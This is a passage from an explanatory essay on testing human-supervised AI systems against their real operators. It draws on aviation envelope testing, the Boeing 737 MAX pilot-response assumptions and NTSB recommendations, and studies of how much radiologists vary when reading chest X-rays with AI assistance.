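# Testing the safe operating limits of AI systems against the people who actually operate them

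## What an operating envelope is when a person is part of the system

Many AI systems are safe only while a person supervises them. A car that steers itself on the motorway needs a driver who will take over when the automation reaches its limits. Software that flags bleeding on head scans needs a radiologist who will notice its mistakes, and an automatic drug pump needs a nurse to monitor it. The organisations that make or buy these systems declare limits on their use, such as the roads on which a driver may switch the automation on or the number of cases one reviewer may handle in a shift. Whether those limits are safe depends on both the machine and the person, but they are often based on a guess about how a typical user will perform. Testing the limits with the people who operate the system measures that performance directly.

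The operator is the person whose monitoring, checking or intervention the AI system's safety depends on. The operator population is everyone who is allowed to operate the system or will do so in practice, including a night-shift stand-in the manual doesn't mention. A lower-end operator is among the weakest in that population on the ability that matters, such as one of the slowest to react or least experienced. The operating envelope is the set of conditions under which someone claims the system is safe, including who operates it and their workload. A rated limit is one stated boundary of that envelope, such as a maximum caseload or a minimum warning time.

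### Envelopes in flight testing

The word "envelope" comes from aviation. An aircraft that flies too fast can break up under the pressure, one that flies too high runs out of air, and one that flies too slowly stalls. In *The Right Stuff for AI*, O'Connor draws on his time as a US Air Force flight test engineer to explain that testers begin in the "heart of the envelope", far from those limits, where they trust the design and the models most. The aircraft taxis slowly, then fast, and the first flight is often just a take-off, a turn around the landing pattern and a landing. The testers then work outward in careful steps, a process called envelope expansion, until they have shown that the aircraft behaves safely at the limits of its design. The results are used to set limits for ordinary crews.

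Those limits lie inside the range that was tested. The European airliner rules, in EASA's *CS 25.1503 Airspeed limitations* and the paragraphs that follow it, require the maximum operating speed to be far enough below the diving speeds used in design and flight test to make it "highly improbable" that a crew will reach the diving speeds by accident. The US rule for smaller helicopters, in *Operating Limitations* in the eCFR (the online edition of US federal regulations), limits the never-exceed speed to 0.9 times the maximum forward speed established for the design.

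Some rated limits already depend on the person operating the system. One is V1, the highest speed at which a pilot can begin to abandon a take-off and still stop within the calculated distance. Under the US airliner rules in eCFR's *Part 25—Airworthiness Standards*, the manufacturer finds the minimum V1 by assuming that an engine fails at a certain speed and adding the speed the aircraft gains before the pilot recognises the failure and takes the first action to stop. If the aircraft is gaining 3 knots every second (an invented figure), a pilot who needs two seconds instead of one raises the minimum V1 by 3 knots, and the aircraft needs more runway. The time budget is the time between the first sign that the operator must act and the moment when it is too late to act.

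The same US rules forbid take-off data that depend on "exceptional piloting skill or alertness". They require procedures that "crews of average skill" can carry out consistently in service, with an allowance for delays. EASA also requires the manufacturer to set a minimum flight crew, in effect a rated limit on people, based partly on each crew member's workload.

Each of these provisions contains an operator assumption, a claim about what the operator will notice, decide or do, and how fast. These assumptions belong in the safety case, which is the written argument and evidence that a system is safe enough to use. Assuming "average skill" is tolerable for airliners because licensing and training have already screened out many of the weakest pilots. It is much riskier for a system that anyone with a driving licence or a hospital login may use. Even in aviation such assumptions can fail, as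 Boeing's assumptions about 737 MAX crews did.

O'Connor recommends envelope expansion for AI, with reservations. An AI system's envelope may have more dimensions than an aircraft's, the same input can give different outputs, and the envelope may keep changing if the system goes on learning. He does not raise a further difficulty with relying on expert operators. Flight testers can explore the edge of the envelope with highly skilled crews, then convert the results for everyone else. That does not work when testers are measuring how well ordinary people catch a machine's errors, because those people's ability is what is being tested. Testers have to bring ordinary operators to the edge, in a simulator or on cases where a mistake harms nobody.

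"Rated operating envelope" is not an established legal term for AI. Its nearest relatives each cover part of the ground:

- The operational design domain of an automated vehicle is the set of conditions (type of road, speed, weather and so on) for which the manufacturer designed the automation. Valiaveedu (2026), in *Operability and Functionality within Advanced Cyber Systems*, describes the US road safety regulator as concentrating on the bounds of this domain and on how the vehicle responds when it leaves them. The domain mostly concerns the surroundings. Vehicle engineers treat the driver's part under a separate heading, controllability, which is the likelihood that the driver or others involved can avoid harm when a system fails or reaches its limit.
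- The intended use and intended user of a medical device are the manufacturer's declaration of what the device is for and who should operate it. This does put the person into the claim, though often as a job title with no performance figure attached.
- A type rating entitles a particular pilot to fly a particular type of aircraft. It bounds the operator population and leaves the machine's limits to other documents.

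### The operator as a component

"Human in the loop" means that a person approves, corrects or can stop what the AI system does, whether by approving each case or by supervising from further off. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller definition of human oversight, partly in response to the EU's AI Act, whose Article 14 will require such oversight for high-risk systems once those duties apply. The paper defines it as one or more people deliberately monitoring the operation and output of an AI system and intervening when necessary to reduce risk. Under this definition, oversight is effective if it makes harm less likely and less severe, so a reviewer's signature on a form is not effective oversight unless it reduces harm.

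Human oversight can reduce harm in three ways, some harder for the operator than others. In a handover, the operator takes control when the AI system fails or reaches the limit of its competence, so the operator must already know what is going on. In error detection, the operator spots a bad output and decides whether to override it. In the most demanding form, which Gaube and colleagues call synergy, the operator intervenes on wrong outputs and leaves right ones alone, well enough that person and machine together do better than either could alone.

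They also separate the people and machines doing a task from those overseeing it. In their hospital example, a radiologist reads scans with the help of an AI tool, and a senior radiologist audits the diagnoses. Either can be the operator for the purposes of an envelope, depending on whose failure would invalidate the safety claim.

Treating a person as a component raises the right questions: how often does this part fail, under what load, and how much does one specimen differ from the next? For a pressure sensor, the answers are on a data sheet. Operators differ from one another, and the same operator differs between the start and the end of a night shift. Unlike a sensor, they also react to the machine, and may trust it more after it has worked well all week. They are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output despite contrary evidence or to miss what the automation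 did not flag. Some problems are worse than a lapse of attention. Gaube and colleagues point out that overseers can add inaccuracies and biases of their own, and that bad design can leave people responsible for preventing harm without the means to do so.

### Counting the errors that get through

A simple model shows how much the operator matters. Call the share of the AI system's errors that the operator fails to catch the miss rate, and the share of correct outputs that the operator replaces with wrong ones the wrongful override rate. Then:

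errors reaching the world = (cases × AI error rate × miss rate) + (cases × (1 − AI error rate) × wrongful override rate)

Suppose an AI system handles 10,000 cases with an error rate of 2%, so it makes 200 errors. Operators who miss 10% of those errors let 20 through, and operators who miss 40% let 80 through. Any test of the AI system alone would give the same 2% in both situations.

Wrongful overrides can add many errors even when they are rare. An operator who wrongly overrides 1% of the 9,800 correct outputs creates 98 new errors.

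| Miss rate | Wrongful override rate | AI errors missed | Correct outputs spoiled | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No operator | – | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| 10% | 0% | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| 40% | 0% | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| 10% | 1% | 20 | 98 | 118 |
| 40% | 1% | 80 | 98 | 178 |

An operator with a 10% miss rate removes 180 errors, and a wrongful override rate of about 1.8% puts them all back. With a 40% miss rate the break-even point falls to about 1.2%. (This counts all errors as equally bad, which they seldom are. A missed haemorrhage is worse than an unnecessary second scan.)

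The formula only tallies errors, and it is easy to misuse. It assumes that an operator who catches an error also corrects it within the time budget. It also treats the rates as fixed, although one may depend on another. For example, if a better AI system makes half as many errors, but its operators relax and their miss rate doubles from 10% to 20%, 20 errors still get through.

Ordinary records rarely show the miss rate, because an error the operator accepted looks just like a correct output until someone notices the harm. Testers therefore use injected errors, which are known AI errors placed in a test or in live work to see whether the operator catches them.

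### Why the average operator is a poor target

An average miss rate works well for predicting the total number of errors if it is weighted by the number of cases each operator handles, but an average can be badly wrong for setting a limit. If the median operator needs six seconds to take back control and the designer allows six seconds of warning, half of the operators will be late.

The classic warning against designing for the average is *The "Average Man"?* (Daniels, 1952), which looked among 4,063 US Air Force flying personnel for men who were average on ten body measurements at once. Daniels defined average generously, as within about 0.3 standard deviations of the mean, which covers roughly the middle 25 to 30% of men on most measurements. For height that meant about 174 to 178 centimetres, and 1,055 men qualified. Of these, 302 also had an average chest, 143 of those an average sleeve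 length, and 73 of those an average crotch height. The next five measurements reduced the group to 28, 12, 6, 3 and then 2 men, and neither of the last two was average on the tenth. Daniels chose measurements useful for clothing, but expected cockpit measurements to give much the same result.

Most of this result comes from multiplying the proportions for each measurement. If the ten measurements were unrelated, the proportions in Daniels's data would leave about one man in 350,000, or an expected 0.01 men in his sample. Body measurements are correlated (tall men tend to have long arms), so the men dropped out more slowly. After five measurements 28 remained, compared with the six expected if the measurements were unrelated.

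*A contemporary investigation into anthropometric dimensions and applications for design* later repeated the exercise on two modern databases, one military and one civilian. The results broadly agreed with Daniels, though this time a few people were within the average range on all ten measurements. The most was three, in the military sample with men and women pooled. All three were men, and no women remained after the sixth measurement. An average over a mixed population can fit one group much worse than another, which is a reason for care when operators include, say, both specialists and trainees.

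The same multiplication applies, at least roughly, to mental skills. An operator has to notice a sign, understand it, decide and act in time, often while busy with something else. Suppose that five abilities matter and that 90% of operators are good enough on each. If the abilities are unrelated, only 59% of operators are good enough on all five. If the same 10% of operators fall short on every ability, the figure is 90%. The real figure is probably in between, because people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others.

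The comparison between body measurements and supervisory abilities has limits. A sleeve can be too long or too short, but nobody fails as a supervisor by noticing an error too soon, so for many abilities only the low end matters. Training can improve skills but not change arm length. A pilot may also be less alert at three in the morning than at noon, while height stays the same. Testers can measure sleeve length in seconds with a tape measure, but they have no comparable instrument for vigilance, so they have to watch people do the actual task. Daniels gives a good reason to distrust the idea of an average operator, but provides no figures for the abilities of real operators.

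His remedy applies more widely than his numbers. A doorway built for a man of average height makes taller men stoop, while one built for a man of 6 feet 1 inch lets 95% of the Air Force population walk through upright. For operators, the equivalent is to set a warning time or caseload that a stated share of them can manage, and to decide what happens to the rest.

### Work as imagined and work as done

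Even a careful measurement of operators is misleading if the test doesn't match the job they really do. *Defining the operating environment*, the University of York's guidance for people who design AI for healthcare, therefore asks them to start from "work as done" (how the job really goes) rather than "work as imagined" (how it should go in principle). One of its examples is an autonomous infusion pump, a device that feeds a drug into the patient's vein and needs a nurse if the patient unexpectedly gets worse. When the alarm sounds, the nurse may be helping another patient, with two more alarms going and the information she needs on a screen in another room. A description of work as imagined would leave out these conditions and include only the alarm and the nurse's arrival.

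So the designer has to find out what the users do and in what order, what information each step requires, who talks to whom, and what else they are doing at the same time. The guidance applies this to emergencies and maintenance as well as routine work, and suggests two methods. Hierarchical task analysis divides a goal into sub-goals and elementary steps, joined by plans such as "repeat steps 1 and 2 until the signal appears, then do step 3". This gives the tester a list of the places where an operator could go wrong. The functional resonance analysis method divides the clinical system into functions and examines how much each varies from day to day and how the variations interact. A slightly late delivery from the pharmacy, a slightly rushed shift change and a slightly quiet alarm may each be harmless, but together they can prevent staff from reaching a patient in time.

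### Testing the AI, the interface and the pair

Developers can test the AI system, the interface, or the person and the AI system together, and a good result on one does not guarantee a good result on another. Testing the AI system on cases with known answers gives its error rate. Testing the interface shows whether people can find the stop button, read the alert and understand what a confidence score means. Only trials in which operators work with the AI system and encounter its errors can give a miss rate or a wrongful override rate. Human-factors validation, which takes place near the end of development, tests whether the intended users can use the system safely in realistic conditions. For an AI system under human supervision, those conditions have to include AI errors.

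*Revising human-systems engineering principles for embedded AI applications* (2023) describes a failure that arose from the combination of the car's design and the driver's behavior. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was not paying attention. The designers had chosen not to alert the driver when the vision system had trouble identifying a possible threat, and the car could not detect a distracted driver. Testing the vision system alone could have revealed that trouble, and testing the displays could have confirmed that every existing alert worked, but neither test would have shown what happens when the vision system has trouble, the car gives no alert and the driver is looking elsewhere.

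The same article traces uncertainty in such systems to the environment, human behaviour and the AI's blind spots, and in 2023 it found little or no consensus on how to test them. Three years later, Gaube and colleagues write that the conditions for effective oversight are still not understood. One difficulty is that a miss rate applies only to a particular version of the AI system used by particular operators, so an update can immediately make the rate out of date. *Revising human-systems engineering principles for embedded AI applications* calls for new trials with people whenever the software changes in a meaningful way, but does not specify which changes are meaningful.

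## Turning assumptions about operators into testable claims

No test can refute the claim "the pilot will respond appropriately", because it doesn't specify which pilot, which signal, what response or how fast. Safety cases contain many claims like it, and engineers rely on them when designing equipment. The best-documented failure of such an assumption involved the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed twice in under five months, killing 346 people. The crashes show how a manufacturer and a regulator can both accept a claim about people that nobody has tested in the conditions that matter. They are poor evidence about how AI systems fail, because the automation involved, MCAS, followed fixed rules and contained no machine learning.

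### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had larger engines than the 737 before it, and Boeing found that they tended to push the nose up when the aircraft flew at a high angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air). Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to counter this. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, explains how the original version worked. If the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up, and either angle-of-attack sensor read above a threshold, MCAS tilted the stabiliser, the horizontal surface at the tail, to push the nose down. The pilots could stop or reverse this with the trim switches on their control wheels. If the reading stayed high, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later.

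To get the aircraft certified, Boeing had to work out what would happen if MCAS acted when it should not. It did this in a functional hazard assessment, in which a manufacturer lists possible failures and puts each in a severity class: minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. Boeing told the NTSB that it had relied on assumptions about pilots, following guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator. The NTSB lists four:

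- Pilots will readily recognise an input they did not command, and can override it by moving the flight controls in the normal way, without a special procedure.
- Countering the failure will not take exceptional skill or strength.
- The pilot will act immediately to relieve any extra force on the controls, by re-trimming or by changing the aircraft's configuration or flight conditions.
- Trained crews will follow the procedures they have memorised for dealing with the failure.

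Boeing used these assumptions on all its models, and they were consistent with the FAA's rules and guidance. The one about skill is really a requirement on the design. The one about memorised procedures is an instruction to crews (Boeing wrote that the procedures "shall be followed") used as a prediction of what crews will do.

Boeing assumed that pilots would respond in time to unintended MCAS activation in normal flight, so it classed the hazard as "major". Boeing used that term for a remote possibility that could reduce the crew's control of the aircraft or increase their workload. Because of this assumption about pilots, Boeing only had to show that the systems behind MCAS met the requirements for a major hazard, which are less strict than those for a hazardous or catastrophic one. In 2016 Boeing revised MCAS to do more at low speeds. Pilots tried the revised function in a simulator,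 and Boeing kept the "major" classification.

### The simulator test and the three flights

Boeing tested its pilots' response in an engineering simulator by making the stabiliser move at the same speed and for the same length of time as MCAS would have moved it. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the control column grow heavier and saw the nose drop. Boeing did not simulate causes of the movement, such as a faulty angle-of-attack sensor. It told the NTSB that it wanted to know how pilots responded to the movement regardless of the cause.

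However, a faulty sensor triggers cockpit warnings as well as MCAS. On both accident flights, and on the Lion Air flight before the first accident, it set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and alerts that airspeed and altitude readings differed between the two sides of the cockpit. The pilots in the simulator had one problem to diagnose, while the airline crews had several at once, just after take-off, with more than one checklist that seemed to apply.

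On that earlier Lion Air flight, the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right. The pilots trimmed against MCAS several times before they noticed the aircraft was trimming itself nose-down. The captain disconnected the electric trim with two cutout switches, reconnected it, saw the problem return and disconnected it again. The crew worked through three checklists and trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight.

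A different crew flew the same aircraft on its next flight, on 29 October 2018, with the same fault. The first officer asked air traffic control for the aircraft's altitude and speed. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in about six minutes. The crew trimmed back each time but did not fully counter the last few inputs. All 189 people on board died.

In March 2019, the Ethiopian Airlines crew discussed the cutout switches after the second nose-down input and apparently used them. By then the aircraft was badly out of trim, and they had to keep pulling on the column to hold it level. About 32 seconds before impact, the flight recorder captured two brief electric trim inputs, which suggests that the switches were on again. Five seconds later the automatic trim pushed the nose down again, and 157 people died in the crash. Four months earlier, the FAA had ordered a change to the flight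 manual telling crews to set those switches to cutout and leave them there for the rest of the flight, but nobody had established whether a crew pulling hard on the column would manage to do that.

The NTSB concluded that the crews responded differently from one another and that none responded as Boeing had assumed. Three crews are too few to estimate a failure rate, and the NTSB notes that training, experience and system design can all affect how pilots respond. But these crews' responses are enough to refute Boeing's assumption that pilots would act immediately.

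The crews also did part of what Boeing expected. It had assumed that pilots would re-trim to relieve the force on the controls, and the Lion Air accident crew did so more than 20 times, but MCAS kept starting again. A tester who checked only whether the pilots trimmed against the first input would have passed that crew.

### The NTSB's recommendations and the FAA's response

The NTSB (2019) sent the FAA seven recommendations, numbered A-19-10 to A-19-16:

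- A-19-10: make Boeing redo the 737 MAX assessments that assumed immediate and correct pilot action, taking account of every alert a failure can set off, and change the design, procedures or training where pilots might act otherwise.
- A-19-11: require the same for all other airliners certified in the US.
- A-19-12: tell foreign regulators about the problem.
- A-19-13: develop robust methods for validating assumptions about how pilots recognise and respond to failures.
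- A-19-14: write those methods into the rules and guidance, and re-examine the assumptions that the guidance already permits.
- A-19-15: develop design standards for tools that show a crew which of several failure indications to deal with first.
- A-19-16: require airliners to have such tools.

Recommendations A-19-13 and A-19-14 matter most for assumptions about operators in general. The problem they address was already known in 2002, when, according to the NTSB, a joint study by the FAA and industry reported that no method existed for estimating the probability of human error with a particular design. The NTSB thought better methods had probably appeared since then, but certification did not require anyone to use them.

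Congress addressed part of the problem in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The Act bars the FAA from certifying a new or amended airliner design unless the manufacturer has used realistic assumptions about pilot response times, based on test data, analysis or other technical validation. The bar takes effect only after the FAA issues certain regulations based on an expert review. In February 2021, Abbott, the FAA's chief adviser on cockpit human factors, reported that the agency was committed to addressing all the 737 MAX recommendations and was starting a literature review on how fast pilots respond to alerts (*FAA Human Factors and Systems Safety Activities*, 2021).

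Three years later, in a review for the FAA titled *Human Factors Information and Processes*, Cardosi, Yahoodik and Lennertz (2024) still found few published response times, partly because manufacturers treat their own measurements as proprietary. They listed the assessment of manufacturers' assumptions about response times and error rates as a research gap, and said the FAA was still compiling data. In September 2025, the FAA's *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* still listed as a challenge the failure of established failure-analysis methods to account for how much pilots vary in what they do and how well they do it. An evaluation aid by Fercho and Watson (2026) helps FAA staff examine the human factors of synthetic vision guidance systems, one kind of cockpit display.

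This work is groundwork, with a tool for one narrow purpose. It falls short of the general validation method that A-19-13 calls for and A-19-14 depends on. It is unclear whether the NTSB has formally closed either recommendation. Manufacturers have supplied some of the missing pieces. In December 2024, the Flight Deck Human Factors Working Group of the General Aviation Manufacturers Association (GAMA) published a method for predicting crew errors, and a year later it published one for choosing representative test pilots.

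### Assumed response times

Certification guidance uses fixed figures for how quickly pilots respond. Under FAA guidance, test pilots wait before responding to a simulated control fault. They allow at least one second for recognising the fault, then one to three seconds for reacting, depending on the phase of flight. A separate rule on out-of-trim aircraft uses three seconds. The delays are needed because test pilots know the fault is coming, so without them the test would make the design look better than it is.

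GAMA's *Boeing 737 MAX Related Reports & Recommendations* (2023), an industry review of the official inquiries, cites the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel that examined the MAX certification. The panel found that manufacturers seemed to treat the test-flight delays as a design assumption that a pilot will respond correctly within four seconds of a malfunction. It found no studies to support these figures. It also noted that a manufacturer has to justify its recognition time only if it assumes less than one second. A manufacturer can therefore assume exactly one second, without specific evidence, for an airline pilot on a routine flight who expects nothing to go wrong.

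The measurements that Cardosi and colleagues collected show how much the answer depends on the signal:

| Situation (all in simulators) | Pilot response time |
|---|---|
| Alert requiring immediate action | 8–11 seconds |
| Collision-avoidance command, early prototype | 1–7 seconds |
| Collision-avoidance command, later prototype, after 40 seconds' warning of the conflict | under 2 seconds |
| Automation unexpectedly stops a descent | 18 seconds on average, among the 7 of 16 pilots who worked out what was happening |

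The figure of 8 to 11 seconds comes from studies in the early 1980s on a single aircraft. It is the sum of two to three seconds to detect the message, five to six to decide what to do and one to two to begin doing it. Deciding takes the most time and is most likely to take longer when several alerts arrive at once. But four seconds may be ample for a clear command that the crew has been told to expect. The fixed figures are wrong mainly when they are assumed to apply in every situation.

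The 18-second average is also misleading because it leaves out the nine pilots who did not work out the problem. Reporting only the average time of those who succeeded makes a design look safer than it is. The pilots came from a French aerospace school, and some had as little as 15 hours' experience with automated functions. When the experimenters added cues showing that the pilot's input conflicted with the automation, all the pilots responded appropriately.

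Cardosi and colleagues add that simulator results are a best case, and that data from one group of pilots may not apply to the whole population. The measurements can still help identify unsafe designs. If pilots take eight seconds at best to respond to one kind of alert, a design that allows four seconds probably doesn't give them enough time.

GAMA accepts that manufacturers may keep using standard response times if they validate them for the particular failure, with representative pilots, in a realistic setting that includes surprise. The official panel wanted the FAA to establish the times from scientific studies and to develop the tools. GAMA wants industry to do most of this work, and cites an FAA order under which the agency approves an applicant's data but not its analytical technique. GAMA has an interest here because it represents the companies that would have to do the tests. It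 is probably right that no regulator can publish one response time that suits every failure. But a regulator can insist on seeing the data, and should be wary of a method that the applicant chose after seeing its own results.

### Writing claims that a test can refute

The same approach works outside aviation. It starts with a list of every point at which safety depends on a person. The FAA's automation framework is useful for this because it classifies automation by task, so that one aircraft can contain several kinds:

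| Category | What the automation does | What safety requires of the pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Assistive | Helps the pilot with the task | Perform and monitor the task |
| Supervised | Performs the task while the pilot monitors it | Notice undesired behaviour, then correct it or take over |
| Alternative | Performs the task unsupervised, but perhaps not in all conditions | Perform the task in the remaining conditions |
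| Autonomous | Performs the task in all conditions, with no means for the pilot to do it | Nothing, for that task |

A product that its maker calls "supervised" may include tasks that nobody can supervise in practice. Going through the product task by task reveals them, and the hierarchical task analysis in the University of York's guidance helps to find the steps. It also helps to search the hazard assessment for any risk that someone rated lower because they expected a person to step in. On the 737 MAX, the assumption that mattered was behind such a rating.

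The FAA framework makes the manufacturer responsible for a system that is safe for "the expected pilot performance and behavior". That is a sensible allocation of responsibility, but the manufacturer still has to say what it expects and why. A usable claim has five parts: who the operator is, what signal the operator receives, what the operator does, how much time there is, and under what conditions. For the MAX, it might have read:

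*An airline crew with standard training, who notice that the aircraft is repeatedly trimming itself nose-down, will set both cutout switches and leave them there, before the force on the column becomes too great to manage, while the stick shaker is running and the airspeed and altitude alerts are on.*

The simulator test left out the last part of that sentence. The time budget is still too vague to test, and Boeing's engineers would have had to replace it with a number of seconds calculated from the aerodynamics. Writing the action out in full also matters, because if the criterion were only "counters the input", the Lion Air accident crew would have counted as successful for most of their last six minutes.

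The analyst then has to rank the claims by the harm that would follow if they were false, judging that harm as though no operator responded. If the ranking already assumes a response, the harm looks smaller and the assumption will seldom be tested thoroughly. Boeing's hazard classification assumed a timely response, and it then helped to decide how strong the rest of the safety evidence had to be.

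The remaining step is to mark each claim with the kind of evidence behind it, if any. A written procedure shows only what the operator should do. A figure borrowed from guidance may have been meant for something else, as the test-pilot delays were. An expert's opinion is better than no evidence. A trial is evidence only for the operators and conditions it included, so Boeing's simulator sessions would have supported the claim "responds to stabiliser movement alone" but not the claim above.

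Nobody can test everything on such a list. GAMA acknowledges this for cockpits and recommends putting more effort into claims where the task is critical, confidence is low, or the design is new, complex or closely connected with other systems. AI systems make the list harder to write as well as to test. With enough patience, engineers could have traced every alert that a bad angle-of-attack reading sets off on a 737 MAX, but they can't trace all the ways an image classifier can be wrong. The list of signals an operator might have to recognise will therefore be incomplete, and engineers should say so in the safety case.

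### An example: "a clinician reviews the output"

Suppose a hospital buys software that checks head scans for bleeding and sorts the radiologist's worklist, moving suspected bleeds to the top and scans it marks as clear to the bottom. The safety case relies on the assumption that "a clinician reviews the output". The dangerous error is a bleed that the software marks as clear. The figures in this example are invented.

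| Part of the claim | Vague version | Testable version |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | A clinician | Any radiologist on the night rota, including trainees and temporary staff |
| Signal | The output | Bleeding visible on a scan that the software has marked clear, with no alert |
| Action | Reviews | Identifies the bleed and phones the treating doctor |
| Time budget | None | 43 minutes from the scan's arrival on the worklist |
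| Conditions | None | One radiologist on duty, up to 12 scans ahead in the queue, ordinary interruptions |

The radiologist's time budget is what remains before the treatment deadline after subtracting the time the other steps take. If treatment has to begin within 60 minutes of the scan, and the software takes 2 minutes and the treating team needs 15, then the radiologist has 43 minutes.

Simple arithmetic is enough to refute this version. Twelve scans at five minutes each take an hour, so the radiologist may not open the scan with the missed bleed until the time budget has run out. The hospital could change how the software sorts the list, add a second reader, or cap the queue at six scans. If that scan has six ahead of it, the radiologist finishes reading it after 35 minutes, which leaves eight minutes for interruptions and the phone call.

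The revised claim also needs a pass mark, for example that radiologists miss or report too late no more than 10% of such bleeds. Testers can then inject errors into realistic night-time worklists, in this case old scans with known bleeds marked clear, and count every bleed that nobody phones through within 43 minutes. If radiologists fail on 30 out of 100, the claim is false as it stands. If they fail on 5, the claim has passed one test, and how far the hospital can rely on that result depends on how many radiologists took part and which ones.

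The original sentence also concealed other claims, which the hospital can now rank:

| Claim | Harm if nobody acts | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist catches a bleed marked clear, in time | Death or brain damage | None |
| The radiologist notices that the software has stopped sorting and looks for urgent scans by hand | Delayed treatment for several patients | A written procedure |
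| The radiologist rejects a false alarm | An unnecessary call, and a delay to other scans | A small daytime trial |

In this invented hospital, the least important claim has the best evidence. This could easily happen in a real hospital, because false alarms are common and easy to study, while missed bleeds are rare and go unnoticed until a patient gets worse. The results of the daytime trial don't apply to the claim about missed bleeds, because an operator rejecting a false alarm starts with a mark on the screen, while one trying to catch a missed bleed has only the scan.

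## How much operators differ

Two people using the same AI system can get very different results, so a limit that is safe for the operators in a trial may not be safe for others. Researchers have measured these differences among radiologists, drivers and members of the public. Their results help test three common assumptions: that a system that helps on average helps everyone, that experienced staff are the safe operators, and that an accurate AI system makes its users accurate.

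### Radiologists reading chest X-rays

The most detailed measurements come from radiology. In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) estimated the effect of AI assistance on each of 140 radiologists. For each X-ray, the software gave the probability of 15 findings, such as a collapsed lung or a broken rib, and the radiologists gave their own probabilities. Of the radiologists, 107 read 30 cases with the software and 30 different cases without it, and the other 33 read the same 60 cases both ways. The researchers scored each answer by its distance from a reference probability, on a scale from 0 to 100, and counted a smaller distance as a gain.

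The radiologists' average gain with the software was close to zero, but individual results ranged from a loss of 1.3 points to a gain of 1.4. Their errors without the software ranged from about 6 to 14 points. On the broadest question, whether the X-ray was abnormal, one radiologist lost 8.9 points and another gained 5.6.

Some of this spread is luck, because nobody read more than a few dozen cases in each condition. Yu and colleagues adjusted for this by pulling each radiologist's estimate towards the average, then split the group at the median. With the software, the upper half's answers still improved by 0.47 points on average, while the lower half's got slightly worse, by 0.36 points, which can't be seen from the overall average.

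Whether an operator gets worse also depends on which errors count. The software raised every radiologist's estimated sensitivity, the share of real findings they report, by between 1.9 and 11.8 percentage points. Its estimated effect on specificity, the share of absent findings they correctly leave out, ranged from a loss of 4.0 points to a gain of 3.1. A hospital worried about missed bleeds would care mostly about sensitivity, and the software looks harmless on that measure. But the radiologists differed far more from one another than the software changed any of them. Without it, their sensitivity ranged from 20% to 93%.

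*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports on the same experiment that Yu and colleagues drew their data from, but covers a larger group of 227 radiologists, so the two papers can't independently confirm each other. Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so Agarwal and colleagues judged each answer against the combined opinion of five chest specialists. By that standard the software was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet giving them the software did not improve their average accuracy.

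When the radiologists could see the software's predictions, the gap between their probabilities and the software's shrank by about 18%. Their average performance stayed flat because gains on some cases offset losses on others. Assistance improved answers when the software was confident that a condition was absent, and when the radiologist was unsure. It made answers worse when the software was unsure, and when the radiologist was already confident that nothing was there.

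### Why extra information can make a reader worse

An ideal reader could never lose on average by seeing one more piece of evidence. To find out what real readers do differently, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model in which a radiologist combines two sources:

log (final odds) = b × log (strength of the AI's evidence) + d × log (odds from own reading)

The strength of the AI's evidence is the factor by which that evidence should multiply the odds that the condition is present. The weights b and d measure how much the radiologist relies on each source. For an ideal radiologist, both weights equal 1, and the AI's evidence counts only for what it adds to what the radiologist has already seen.

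The radiologists departed from this in two ways. They gave the software less weight than their own reading (b was smaller than d), which is the opposite of automation bias. They also treated the software's opinion as independent of their own, although both came largely from the same image.

Suppose a radiologist is 80% sure of a finding, which is odds of 4 to 1, and the software's evidence taken alone would multiply the odds by 4. If the software has merely picked up the same shadow, it adds nothing, and the right answer is still 80%. A radiologist who treats the two as independent multiplies the odds to 16 to 1, or 94%. If she gives the software only half weight, she reaches 8 to 1, or 89%. She has underweighted the software and still ended up too sure. (The numbers are invented.)

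Agarwal and colleagues show that underweighting alone would never make a reader worse, because she would move in the right direction but stop short. The assistance can do harm because of double counting. Training that tells staff to trust the software either more or less would not correct double counting.

Bad predictions also made the radiologists less accurate. When the software was within 20 points of the reference, Yu and colleagues found an average gain of 0.7 points. When it was more than 80 points out, the radiologists' answers were 17 points worse than without it. Only 371 readings were in the second group, compared with more than 176,000 in the first, so these losses barely affect the average, even though they occur in the cases where a safety claim relies on the radiologist.

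AI assistance does not always make some operators worse, however. In a workplace experiment, *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), the AI system was right 85% of the time, no worker was more accurate than that on their own, and every worker improved with its help. This is probably because every worker stood to gain by moving towards the AI's answer, whereas about a fifth of the radiologists were already better than their software. The size of the gain still varied, and workers improved more when their reliance on the AI was private. When it was visible, a quarter fewer workers beat the AI's 85%.

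### Experience, rank and ability

Organisations usually decide who may operate a system by job title and years of service. Yu and colleagues tested whether such facts could identify the radiologists who gained from the software. They had survey answers from 136 radiologists on years of experience (the median was six), specialisation in chest radiology, and previous use of AI tools. A perfect predictor would have split the radiologists into halves whose average gains differed by 0.83 points. With the best prediction from all three facts, the group predicted to gain more gained 0.07 points on average, and the other group gained 0.09. Each of those two averages is uncertain by about 0.3 points either way, so the study could have missed a modest effect of experience.

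Other studies disagree, though not strongly. *The virtual reference radiologist* (2024) reports the largest improvements among radiologists with little experience. But the whole study moved from 181 correct diagnoses out of 240 to 188, a difference that was not statistically significant, and a breakdown of seven extra diagnoses by experience can't carry much weight. In *Deep Learning for Chest X-ray Diagnosis* (2024), 111 radiologists read 50 X-rays without AI and then 50 others with it:

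| Rank | Number | Average score without AI | Average score with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior | 50 | 593 | 613 |
| Intermediate | 32 | 597 | 622 |
| Senior | 29 | 599 | 616 |

The second batch may have been easier, or the doctors may have got better with practice, so the improvement proves little. Comparing the ranks is more useful because everyone read the same batches, and the results are almost the same across ranks in both columns.

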